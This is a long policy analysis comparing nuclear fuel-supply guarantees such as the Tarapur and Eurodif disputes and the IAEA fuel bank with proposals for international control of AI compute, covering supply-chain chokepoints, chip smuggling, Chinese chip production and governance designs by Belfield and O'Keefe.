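In 2006 South Africa's minister of minerals and energy, Buyelwa Sonjica, objected on commercial grounds, warning against creating "another kind of cartel". Four companies then had about 97% of the international market for low-enriched uranium. Gumbi quoted two writers who asked why a few countries should keep the business if it was profitable, and why they were so keen to keep it if it was not. Yudin answered that existing and planned plants could meet demand for two decades, and that a newcomer's centrifuges would be several decades behind. This is a good economic reason not to build another plant, but not building one would leave the market to the incumbents.

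Finally, the states asking for restraint included those with nuclear weapons. Gumbi wanted any control of the fuel cycle to go together with disarmament because "you cannot proliferate what you do not have". He thought governments should worry most about material that nobody inspected or guarded properly, whereas the proposals concentrated on civil material that inspectors already monitored. He also cited the complaint that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states were the permanent members of the Security Council and controlled most legitimate nuclear sales. They could therefore keep their weapons while selling nuclear fuel to others, and could veto any attempt by the Council to punish them.

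Yudin concluded that distrust was the central obstacle and that governments could eventually solve the technical and legal problems. In the long run, he favoured placing all enrichment plants, including the suppliers' own, under multinational ownership. Austria, Russia, Sweden and Britain funded his project, and all but Sweden had their own proposals under discussion. His diagnosis fits the fear of a cut-off, which a long record of reliable deliveries might reduce. It fits the complaint about unequal rules less well, since a customer can fully trust its supplier and still object to having fewer rights.

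Joint ownership might not have satisfied the objectors either. The Group of 77 declined to endorse a German plan for a new enrichment plant on extraterritorial land under IAEA supervision, arguing that the agency should not run a commercial company.

### Tarapur

Two disputes did the most to sustain the fear that fuel supplies would be cut off. In the first, the United States had agreed to supply all the fuel for India's power station at Tarapur, and India had agreed to use no other, as President Carter recalled in the American Presidency Project's *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*. The agreement ran from 1963 to 1993. After India's nuclear explosion, Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. After a grace period, the act made exports conditional on "full-scope" safeguards, meaning inspection of all the customer's peaceful nuclear activities. India accepted safeguards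 at Tarapur but refused to extend them to its whole programme.

The State Department thought the grace period covered two pending applications for Tarapur fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses exports, disagreed and in May 1980 declined to issue the licences. Carter (1980), in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, overrode the commission and authorised almost 40 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. One reason he gave was that, if the fuel did not come, India might claim that the United States had broken the agreement and so released India from its obligation not to reprocess the American fuel it already had.

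Congress could still have stopped the shipments if both chambers had voted against them. The House did so by 298 to 98, but the Senate let them go ahead by 48 to 46, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. But only one of the two shipments that the United States released that year arrived, the Indian foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told the upper house of parliament in October 1982. The Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982) records his argument that a law passed in 1978 could not alter an agreement made in 1963. The US government replied to this argument that it had to obey its own law.

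In July 1982 the United States suggested that France take over as fuel supplier on the same terms. France then asked for some safeguards to continue after 1993, a condition India had already rejected when the Americans proposed it. One member of the house told Rao to stop harping on the agreement and arrange a domestic supply. Another said that India had been trying for six to eight years to get French fuel for a different reactor, without success. French fuel reached Tarapur in May 1983.

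Some Americans thought India was at fault. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a private group's legal brief, argued that India had breached the agreement and that Washington should suspend the French deliveries until India promised to perform its obligations. Carter's message was more cautious. He called India's refusal of full-scope safeguards and its failure to rule out further explosions matters of serious concern, but he did not describe either as a breach. India had also not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it was not bound by it. The United States clearly stopped performing its side of the supply agreement, though India's conduct may have given it an excuse.

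Yudin describes politically motivated cut-offs as very rare. He discusses two cases, the dispute over Eurodif and a brief American postponement of deliveries in 1974, which affected all customers, including states with no connection to India's explosion. He does not include the stoppage at Tarapur after 1978. Whether that stoppage counts as political depends on who is classifying it. Americans could call it a non-proliferation measure, which the fuel reserves deliberately do not cover, while India considered it a broken contract. A guarantee of compute against "political" refusals would also need somebody to decide which refusals were political.

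### Iran and Eurodif

The second dispute began in 1974, when Iran lent $1 billion for the construction of Eurodif's plant in France. In 1977 it agreed to pay another $180 million for 10% of the company, which entitled it to 10% of the enriched uranium. After the 1979 revolution Iran withdrew from the agreement and demanded its loan back. The parties settled in 1991, and Iran received $1.6 billion, including interest.

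According to Yudin's account of the dispute, Iran still wanted its uranium, but Eurodif refused to deliver any, saying that the supply contract had expired in 1990. Iran considered the refusal political, especially because it remained an indirect owner of 10% of Eurodif, through its 40% stake in a Franco-Iranian company that held 25%.

By this account, Iran withdrew first, which makes Eurodif a weaker example of a supplier's bad faith than Tarapur. Iran objects that the settlement returned its money but did not restore its supply. Only French law governed the company, so Iran's shares gave it no practical way to obtain fuel. A non-aligned state that buys part of a facility abroad could face the same problem after a change of government at home or in the host country.

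### Two designs and two votes

In 2006 the United States launched the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, under which a few supplier states would provide fuel and deal with it after use. The proposal originally separated "fuel cycle states", which would enrich and reprocess, from "reactor states", which would only run power stations. Many states strongly disapproved. Yudin partly blames this and similar proposals for the belief that any multilateral arrangement takes away Article IV rights. Other sponsors noticed the reaction. The World Nuclear Association had also wanted customers to renounce enrichment, but had dropped the requirement by March 2009. A year later only one active proposal, from a group of six supplier countries, still explicitly included it.

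Neither the IAEA bank nor the Russian reserve at Angarsk required recipients to renounce anything, but this did not immediately win over the objectors. The Board declined to advance either plan in June 2009. That November, Russia requested a vote on its reserve, and the Board approved it by 23 votes to eight, with three abstentions. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* cites a diplomat who said that the states withholding support were worried about their Article IV rights, although the resolution included an assurance that it would not affect them.

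The Board approved the IAEA bank on 3 December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. The plan stated that members' rights to establish or expand their own fuel production "shall remain intact", but the country-by-country record in Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* shows that none of the eight states that had opposed the Russian reserve voted for the bank. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, Pakistan was absent, and Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board. The bank won more support than the Russian reserve partly because of this change in membership and partly because of a year of American lobbying. Some governments had also complained in 2009 that they had too little time to consider the Russian plan.

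The states outside the two Cold War camps did not vote as a bloc. Jordan, Kenya, Niger and Singapore, all members of the Non-Aligned Movement, supported the bank, while Brazil, an observer, abstained. India had abstained on the Russian reserve but voted for the bank, saying it wanted to take part as a supplier. It could not draw on the stock itself because it lacked full-scope safeguards. Iran had no seat on the Board. Fox News' *IAEA board approves nuclear fuel bank* reports that Iran's envoy called the bank "a new problem", and interprets this as a reference to Iran's exclusion over doubts about its programme.

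Dropping the demand for renunciation was probably necessary to get the bank approved. It persuaded the main objectors that they could let the proposal pass, but not that the bank was in their interest.

### The proposed Iranian consortium

The idea of sharing a plant returned in the American-Iranian talks of 2025. The United States proposed a regional nuclear power consortium that would enrich uranium outside Iran, according to Avaz's *Teheran se sprema na novi nuklearni dogovor sa SAD*, which relays a New York Times report. The Gulf states had earlier suggested a Middle East enrichment consortium that might operate in a neutral country elsewhere. The talks failed, and a twelve-day war followed that included strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities. Two Iranian officials later told the Times that Tehran still preferred the consortium to other options.

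Shortly before war broke out again on 28 February 2026, four Iranian officials described a plan to suspend most nuclear work for three to five years and then join a regional consortium. i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment*, citing the New York Times, reports that Iran would have kept enrichment at 1.5% for medical research. American negotiators were demanding that Iran permanently dismantle its three main nuclear sites. Both governments could discuss a consortium while disagreeing about whether Iran would enrich any uranium itself.

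Neither side is known to have formally abandoned the consortium, but there is no sign that anyone has set it up. Reports of the later negotiations mostly concern the uranium Iran already has. In May, Iran offered to dilute some of its highly enriched stock and send the rest to a third country, provided it got the uranium back if the talks failed or Washington later left the agreement. ARY News' *Iran laid out counterproposal to US over enriched uranium* (2026) also reports that President Trump rejected Iran's response as "totally unacceptable". Iran had an obvious reason to demand a return clause, because Trump had withdrawn from the 2015 nuclear deal in his first term.

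By September, Iran wanted the United States to act on its commitments before Iran reopened the Strait of Hormuz and nuclear talks resumed, according to The National's *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (2026). A preliminary draft at the end of October again included sending the highly enriched uranium to an agreed third country, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran-US draft proposes uranium transfer, Hormuz reopening within 7 days* (2026). But Iran's security chief has insisted that the uranium will stay in the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. A joint plant would need years of cooperation, and the two governments have not yet agreed on which of them should act first.

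### The suppliers' reply

Supporters of the guarantees answered that a state that insists on enriching its own uranium, even when fuel is available at a fair price, may want something no guarantee can provide. Yudin, who was sympathetic to the non-suppliers, accepted part of this. He listed national prestige among the motives for enrichment and thought joint ownership might satisfy it. If a state wanted a weapon, or the option of building one quickly, he expected a multilateral arrangement to help expose its intentions but not to change them.

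Corey Hinderstein of the Nuclear Threat Initiative made a related argument to Horner that did not accuse anyone of bad faith. She said a government might acquire enrichment technology for innocent reasons and a later one might misuse it. The more countries had the technology, the more likely it was to reach a country that would misuse it, through legal or illegal exports.

Outsiders cannot infer a state's motive for enriching uranium from the economics. Fuel makes up only a few percent of the cost of nuclear electricity, so a small, inefficient enrichment plant can be reasonable insurance for a state that has invested billions of dollars in reactors and does not trust its suppliers. It can also be a first step toward being able to build nuclear weapons. Iran can cite Eurodif as a reason to produce its own fuel, but it has enriched uranium to 60%, far beyond what ordinary power reactors need.

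## Which parts of the compute supply chain could be controlled

The nuclear schemes could concentrate on enrichment because most reactor fuel and every uranium bomb depend on it. The supply chain for computing power has no single step like that. An AI chip goes through several factories, usually in several countries, before anyone trains a model on it, and a multinational body could intervene at any step. Depending on the step, it might license sales (approve or refuse them), receive a share of the output, own a stake in a company, or own the facility itself.

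### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Chip factories use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, a process called lithography. Finer patterns fit more transistors, the switches that do the arithmetic, onto each chip. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Sastry and colleagues note that these machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Factories can use older machines to print finer patterns, though not the finest, by printing each layer in several passes, which is slower and costs more. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, thinks China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

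A joint body could license each sale of an EUV machine, but this would not restrict the machines already in factories, which print phone chips as well as AI chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chip production in 2022. That share has presumably risen. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

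Most AI chip designers own no factories and send their designs to a foundry, or contract manufacturer, which is nearly always Taiwan's TSMC. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips, and South Korea's Samsung had the rest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that almost all AI computing power still comes from a single Taiwanese foundry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of factories that matter for AI chips at fewer than 20.

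Because a foundry works from its customers' designs, it knows which wafers will become AI chips. A joint body could therefore approve individual orders, or claim a fixed share of the AI wafers, without affecting the foundry's other production. Taiwan would have to give up some control over its most important company. It might also be unable to sign the necessary treaty, because most governments do not recognise it as a state and China claims it.

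High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. The established makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, while China's CXMT is only now increasing its output. Leading AI chips depend on HBM, so requiring licences for HBM sales would affect AI much more specifically than requiring them for lithography machines.

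Packaging then joins the processor and the memory on a thin piece of silicon with very dense wiring. TSMC does this for Nvidia too. Packaging is one of the last stages at which the chips are all in a few places, so inspectors could count them there and record who buys them. Belfield proposes a registry with a unique number for every advanced chip. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring the EUV machines, fabrication, memory production and every step from packaging to server assembly.

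Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips. Estimates from 2021 to 2023 put its share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at over 90%, but that figure excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom recently shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's chips in one quarter. It forecasts 5.9 million Nvidia chips in 2026, or about 1.5 million a quarter. A body that controlled only Nvidia's chips would miss a large and growing supply, though that supply also comes from American companies.

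A minority stake in Nvidia would give a joint body dividends and some votes, but no power over who gets the chips. A share of Nvidia's output would be more useful, and there is a near precedent. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes an American deal to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, about 8% of Nvidia's expected production in 2026.

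Most of the finished chips end up in the United States, which has 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China has about 10%, including chips it makes itself. It may have more, since the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Several of them rent it out through their cloud businesses.

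The data centre is the only step where anyone can observe whether chips are training a large model or answering users' questions. A joint body could own a data centre, take a stake in one, or hold a veto over its largest jobs, but anybody with chips and electricity can build another.

| Step | Main suppliers | Difficulty of substitution | Precision | What a joint body could hold | State that would give up control |
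|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML alone for EUV | Very high; older machines are slower and costlier | Poor: the machines print all kinds of chips | Licence for each machine | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with almost all AI compute | High | Fair: picks out AI chips but not their use | Licence for each order, or a share of output | Taiwan |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | High, but falling as CXMT expands | Fair | Licence or quota | South Korea, United States |
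| Packaging | TSMC for Nvidia's chips | High | Fair, and inspectors can count single chips | Licence to ship, tied to a registry | Taiwan |
| Design | Nvidia, then Google, Amazon and AMD | Moderate | Fair | Share of output | United States |
| Data centre and cloud | Five American firms with 71% | Low for anyone who has chips | Good: shows what the chips are doing | The facility, a stake or a veto | Mainly the United States; elsewhere the host |

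The early steps of the supply chain have few suppliers, but controls there cannot separate frontier training from other work. That separation is possible at data centres, which are the easiest part of the chain to replace. Controlling chips alone would also apply to much ordinary computing, since most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, according to Epoch AI.

The last column of the table understates the American role. American export rules cover many chips made in foreign factories, so the US government would in practice have to give up some control at nearly every step.

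Some states at the chokepoints have little compute of their own. Winter-Levy (2026) reports in *The Compute Coalition* that South Korea has no major AI cluster known to be in operation, although its companies make much of the memory. South Korea could at least bargain with its memory exports, but no non-aligned state has a company as important at any step before the data centre. Non-aligned states would therefore have a say over chip production only if the states with such companies granted it.

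### Chips and enriched uranium

Belfield supports the nuclear analogy by counting suppliers. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. By this measure, compute should be easier to control than nuclear equipment. However, the count covers only firms at the leading edge. Buyers who will accept slower chips have more suppliers to choose from, including Chinese firms.

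*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. It compares the effect of compute on a model's capabilities to the effect of the amount of fissile material on a weapon's yield. Sastry and colleagues instead compare chips to centrifuges, data centres to enrichment plants, and data to the uranium that the plants process.

The second comparison is more accurate, and it complicates a two-tier arrangement. A fuel bank supplies a state with fuel that its reactor uses up, while the centrifuges stay elsewhere. A bank that supplied chips would in effect be supplying centrifuges, because the recipient could use the chips repeatedly and for any purpose. Providing computing time in someone else's data centre would be closer to supplying fuel.

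Critics of the nuclear analogy argue that AI lacks the dividing line between peaceful and harmful uses that makes nuclear control possible. In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out that a country can run power reactors without producing bomb-grade uranium or separating plutonium. But an AI model that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

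Klyman and Piliero are right about models and chips, but the line between civilian and military nuclear technology is less sharp than they suggest, since the same centrifuges serve both purposes. Inspectors can tell the two uses apart by measuring the concentration of uranium-235. They can also measure how much computing a training run uses, but no compute threshold has a comparable physical meaning. Weapons-grade uranium has one main use, while a very large training run may produce only a better office assistant.

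AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the broader objection that AI is a general-purpose technology with no equivalent of enriched uranium. The article describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get. Compute is the closest equivalent, but smugglers have moved advanced chips to China in large numbers, and Chinese firms may eventually learn to make what a few companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States make now.

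Unlike some other critics, Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can control compute and use it to limit who builds the most advanced models. Their doubts are about what happens after training. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them, which is impossible with enriched uranium, and many models one generation behind the frontier are already free to download. Control of compute therefore has to work before a training run finishes.

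AI Frontiers adds that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance. If so, a non-aligned state could give up frontier training and still get much of the benefit of AI, which makes a two-tier bargain easier to accept. But that state's restraint would also be less valuable to the states asking for it, because models below the frontier could still do serious harm.

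### Chinese chips

How excludable compute is depends on how much of it bypasses the chokepoints, most obviously through China's own chip industry. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that domestic chips now have more than half of the Chinese market. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cites a claim by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that Nvidia's share in China had fallen to zero. Huang was probably talking about new sales in China, which would leave out the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers already own, smuggle in or rent abroad.

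A majority of the Chinese market still amounts to little computing power by American standards. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal on paper to about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would equal 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within the estimate's range. Huawei's best chip does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The comparison leaves out other Chinese designers, as well as Google and Amazon.

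Limited access to the supply chain's chokepoints is the main constraint on Huawei's AI chips. Huawei relies on the foundry SMIC, which lacks extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines and so fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is currently even more serious. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of Huawei's chips this year will use memory stockpiled from Samsung or smuggled in. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, which suits a chip designed for part of inference but makes it less useful for training.

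Forecasts of when this will change differ widely. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese HBM alone. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumes much faster growth, to four million Huawei chips in 2027, but still puts Huawei at only 2% of Nvidia's computing power that year. By contrast, Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity* predicts that China will reach "escape velocity" in AI processors in 2027 or 2028 and in the latest generation of HBM in 2028. These forecasts partly measure different things, because China could stop depending on foreign suppliers and still produce far less than they do.

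Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, but that is still enough for large training runs. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 32,000 H100-class chips, the equivalent of less than 4% of Huawei's production this year. Huawei's immature software would raise that number, perhaps doubling it. China can therefore already pass the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that several regulators use, with chips that no foreign government controls.

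For the rest of this decade, then, Chinese chip production mainly weakens control over the training of models behind the frontier. Chinese production would also weaken control over frontier training if an agreement stopped everyone else from advancing, because Chinese factories could reach a fixed limit much sooner than they could catch up with Nvidia.

For now, other countries cannot easily switch to Chinese suppliers. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports that Huawei plans no large-scale exports of AI chips because it cannot meet demand at home, though it may send limited quantities to some countries with urgent needs. A non-aligned state that fell out with the United States would therefore have trouble replacing American chips.

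### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling gives Chinese developers the same chips that American developers use. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in China and about 4% of the world total, which had just passed 15 million according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A single developer with all 660,000 in one cluster could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, but the chips are probably scattered among many buyers.

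The wide range reflects how little anyone knows about the trade. Some of the evidence comes from mismatched customs records. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though the gap does not prove that the servers missing from Malaysia's records contained them.

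Chinese companies have also rented restricted chips in other countries. American rules generally allowed this, subject to some conditions, so Epoch AI did not count it as smuggling in its estimate. The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China.

In November 2026 President Trump authorised a crackdown on the diversion of Nvidia chips to China, for the third time that year. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had repeatedly stalled it, according to an Axios story relayed in Reuters' *Lutnick stalled Trump's crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule, effective immediately, that requires overseas data centres serving companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran to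 identify their end users. It also requires licences for the most advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, as *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports.

The Megaspeed case suggests that enforcement was slow for political as well as practical reasons. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back the restrictions to avoid damaging relations with China. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule appeared, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

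The supplier state can also loosen its own controls. In January 2026 the United States cleared the way for Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip previously barred from export there, in return for 25% of the proceeds. Free Malaysia Today's *US sets tariff on certain chips as part of Nvidia-China deal* (2026) reports that Nvidia's most advanced processors remained off limits.

Smuggling, renting and licensed sales weaken control over both frontiers, since they can provide enough modern chips for serious training. A joint body could close some of these gaps by giving Malaysia or Singapore a part in the inspections instead of only making their companies apply for licences. But acting against a company like Megaspeed took a single government two years, and a joint body would need the consent of more governments before it could act.

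### Getting more from fewer chips

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. CNAS cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about an eighth of that in two years, and training it in 90 days would require about 4,000 H100-class chips instead of 32,000. After about four and a half years, it would take only 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly 320 chips for 90 days. The estimate concerns language models and may not hold for that long, but even progress at half that rate would weaken compute controls within a decade.

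Scarce computing power gives Chinese companies a particular reason to look for such savings. In written testimony to the US House committee on China, Chan describes their heavy use of "mixture-of-experts" designs, which activate only part of a model for each token and so need less computing to run. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and R1 performed about as well. CNAS suspects that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how. If so, efficiency does not fully explain how quickly DeepSeek caught up.

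Better algorithms do little to weaken control over the frontier, because the developers with the most chips can also use them to train more capable models. But they severely weaken control over older capabilities. A few years after governments sign an agreement, far more states and companies will be able to reproduce the capabilities that prompted it, using chips that the agreement may no longer restrict.

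### Training over several sites

Developers can do without fast links between sites if each site trains on many batches independently and the sites combine their results only occasionally. This usually makes training somewhat less efficient, but it could let a developer divide 32,000 chips among 20 sites of 1,600 chips. Each site would be easier to hide or to keep below a reporting limit.

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues considered training across a very large number of gaming processors technically infeasible, but saw no basic reason why it would stay that way. Training across twenty well-connected professional data centres would be much easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives distributed training and secret data centres as reasons for an international regime to track chips from the factory instead of relying on inspecting large buildings.

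Splitting a training run across data centres does not reduce the number of chips it needs, and may increase it, so it makes little difference to a body that tracks every advanced chip. A body that only inspects large data centres could lose track of runs at the previous frontier first, because smaller runs are easier to split, and then of runs at the current frontier. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if distributed training or algorithms improved greatly.

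### The step with the most control

TSMC's fabrication and packaging offer the most control over who can get computing power. TSMC carries out both steps for most of the world's AI chips, it can tell AI chips from other products, and a competitor would need years to match it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a good second point of control because it is what Chinese chipmakers currently lack most. ASML's position is even stronger than TSMC's, but licensing its machines takes effect too slowly and affects too many other products to be the main control.

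A joint body would also have to watch for new factories. Scher and colleagues point out that AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can produce them for much longer. They worry especially about a country that joins an agreement, builds up its own chip industry and then leaves.

Control through the chip factories could last a few years or well into the 2030s. Futurum forecasts that China will make its own advanced processors and memory by 2028, after which it could ignore a body that controlled only TSMC and the Korean memory makers. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei hopes by 2031 to match the transistor density of the process that TSMC plans to introduce in 2029. Epoch AI's forecast is more persuasive for the frontier because it models the supply of memory and the limits of Chinese lithography in detail.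 Control over any fixed level of capability will end sooner, because China can already reach 10²⁶ FLOP with its own chips, and if efficiency keeps improving at the estimated rate, a middle-income state with a few thousand chips could produce an equivalent model in about two years.

None of this lets the body see what a chip is doing after delivery, so it would also need rights inside data centres. Non-aligned states have more to offer as hosts for data centres. Winter-Levy's financial model ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive places to build them, mainly because large projects get electricity fastest there. India ranks fifth, but would rank second if it could bring projects into operation a year sooner.

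## Who would own and run the controlled compute

The proposals differ in what they would put under joint control. Some would let a group of governments decide which countries may buy advanced chips, while companies would still own and run them. Others would have governments own the data centres used for the largest training runs. A few would pool only the compute that their members have or can build.

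Very few states make the chips, so controlling sales requires only their consent. Joint ownership requires far more money and trust, since one country has to host the facility and the others have to trust the host to let them use it.

### The IAEA's dual mandate

Several of the designs borrow from the IAEA, whose statute gives it two jobs. Under Article II, the agency must spread the benefits of atomic energy around the world and ensure, as far as it can, that its help does not serve a military purpose. The first job gives states with little nuclear industry a reason to join and accept the second. Belfield counts 178 of the United Nations' 193 members in the IAEA and proposes an International AI Agency with a similar dual mandate: to promote research and access to frontier AI, and to try to ensure that nobody develops or deploys it unsafely or insecurely.

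"Unsafe" is harder to judge than "military" because two governments can look at the same test results and honestly disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release. Belfield expects evidence from shared evaluations to narrow such disagreements. That seems plausible for specific dangers, such as help with making pathogens, but less so for risks nobody has seen yet.

Article II of the statute also covers only help that the IAEA gives or supervises, which is less than people often assume. Most states accepted wider inspections only later, mainly through the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI agency with the same wording in its statute would have little power over a company that did not want its help. Belfield therefore adds the Secure Chips Agreement, which makes access to chips depend on the agency's findings.

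### Control over who may buy chips

Belfield wrote his paper in September 2024 and posted it online in July 2025, so it starts from the politics of 2024. It builds partly on an American executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The sequence of steps requires the United States to have some national rules of this kind, but not that specific order.

Under Belfield's scheme, a country such as Brazil would need national rules for frontier AI before it could import a large number of the newest chips. Developers would tell the government before starting a frontier training run, submit a risk assessment, and protect the model's weights against theft. Data centres would report how customers used their chips, and independent testers would examine the model before its release. Over time, the government might require its approval before both training and release.

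The International AI Agency would then compare Brazil's rules and practice with a common standard. Belfield expects the standard to grow out of cooperation among national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. At first the agency would do little more than check whether companies had published what they had promised. It would later add remote monitoring and eventually inspect the largest data centres. He warns that this could take a long time, as it did at the IAEA, which did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

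If the agency found Brazil compliant, the members of the Secure Chips Agreement would let their companies export chips there in large quantities. A registry would record each chip from factory to data centre. If Brazil later stopped complying, new shipments would stop. The chips it already had would keep working, but Belfield thinks they would soon be out of date, so a state could not escape the agreement by stockpiling.

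Certification would remove one reason for refusing a sale, but Belfield does not describe a duty to sell. The American government could still deny a licence for other reasons, and Nvidia could prioritise its best customers.

The agreement could also start without Brazil's consent. Belfield thinks it needs the active participation of only five chip-producing countries: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. This makes it relatively easy to set up, but the countries most affected by the controls might have no part in designing them. Belfield does not say how the agency would vote on whether a state complied, or who would hear an appeal.

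Another difficulty is that Belfield's agency would monitor companies and computing clusters, but the sanction would fall on the state. He contrasts his agency with a proposed International AI Organisation, which would certify whole jurisdictions, as aviation and shipping bodies do. Under his plan, a Brazilian company that hid a training run could endanger the chip supply of every Brazilian hospital and university. The agency would have to decide when a company's offence was also its government's.

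O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" relies on the same power to withhold chips but proposes a broader agreement, with three commitments that support one another. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, though only against catastrophic risks, and coordinate their export controls. To compensate them for the burdens of both, the states that gained most from AI would pay to share its benefits. O'Keefe wants the likely recipients to take the lead in saying which benefits would attract them, and to help shape the whole package from the beginning. In Belfield's scheme, by contrast, a customer meets a standard that others may already have written.

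A central organisation would publish the standards, but each member would write them into its own law. O'Keefe compares this with the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The organisation's experts would inspect members, and members would assess one another. Powerful members would also use their own intelligence services and police, as they already do in other fields. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software.

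O'Keefe expects the arrangement to resemble COCOM at first, the committee through which Western states coordinated their export controls during the Cold War. Later, the members might adopt procedures to restrain the most powerful among them. He gives no voting rule, so it is hard to say how much restraint the United States would accept. He also does not settle how to pay for the organisation, although he expects it to need a sizeable budget and notes that arms control bodies have often struggled for money.

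Both designs assume that private companies do most frontier training and that governments will regulate them in good faith. O'Keefe acknowledges that these assumptions may fail if governments start developing frontier AI themselves or regulate national champions leniently for security reasons. A government that developed its own frontier AI would be inspecting its own project.

### Joint ownership of the training facility

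Joint ownership would let the partners observe the training runs directly. Belfield proposes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership", in which governments and companies would buy the chips together and train frontier models on them. He expects rising costs to push developers toward this arrangement. He estimates that a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP could be possible by 2030 and would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, about five gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Under the usual assumptions of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip and a 90-day run, it would take about 32 million H100s, which is consistent with his estimate.

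The participating governments would be the United States and democratic allies such as Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU members. The participating companies could include Nvidia, ASML, TSMC, the large American cloud providers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments would probably borrow their share of the money, and companies and large investors would provide the rest. The facility would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies.

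Belfield considers three ways to make decisions. Decisions could require every member's agreement, which he compares to the UN Security Council (though there only the five permanent members can block a decision alone). Each state could have one vote, as in the IAEA's General Conference. Or each could have some basic votes and earn more by contributing money, as in the International Monetary Fund (IMF). He thinks the United States would probably reject all three, because it would risk deadlock or being outvoted. It would more likely make the decisions itself after informing or consulting its partners.

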